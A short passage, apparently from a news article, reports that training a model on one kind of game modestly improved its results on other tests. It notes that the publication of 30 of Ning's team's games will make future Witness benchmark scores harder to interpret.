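Training on one kind of game can therefore improve a model's results on other tests, although the gains were modest in this experiment. The full training run took about 950 hours of processor time, which is very little by the standards of the leading companies. If those companies' training carries over in the same way, a benchmark that developers haven't noticed should improve too, but later or by less than the famous one. Future Witness scores will be harder to interpret, because Ning's team has now published 30 of its games and any developer can train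 on them.
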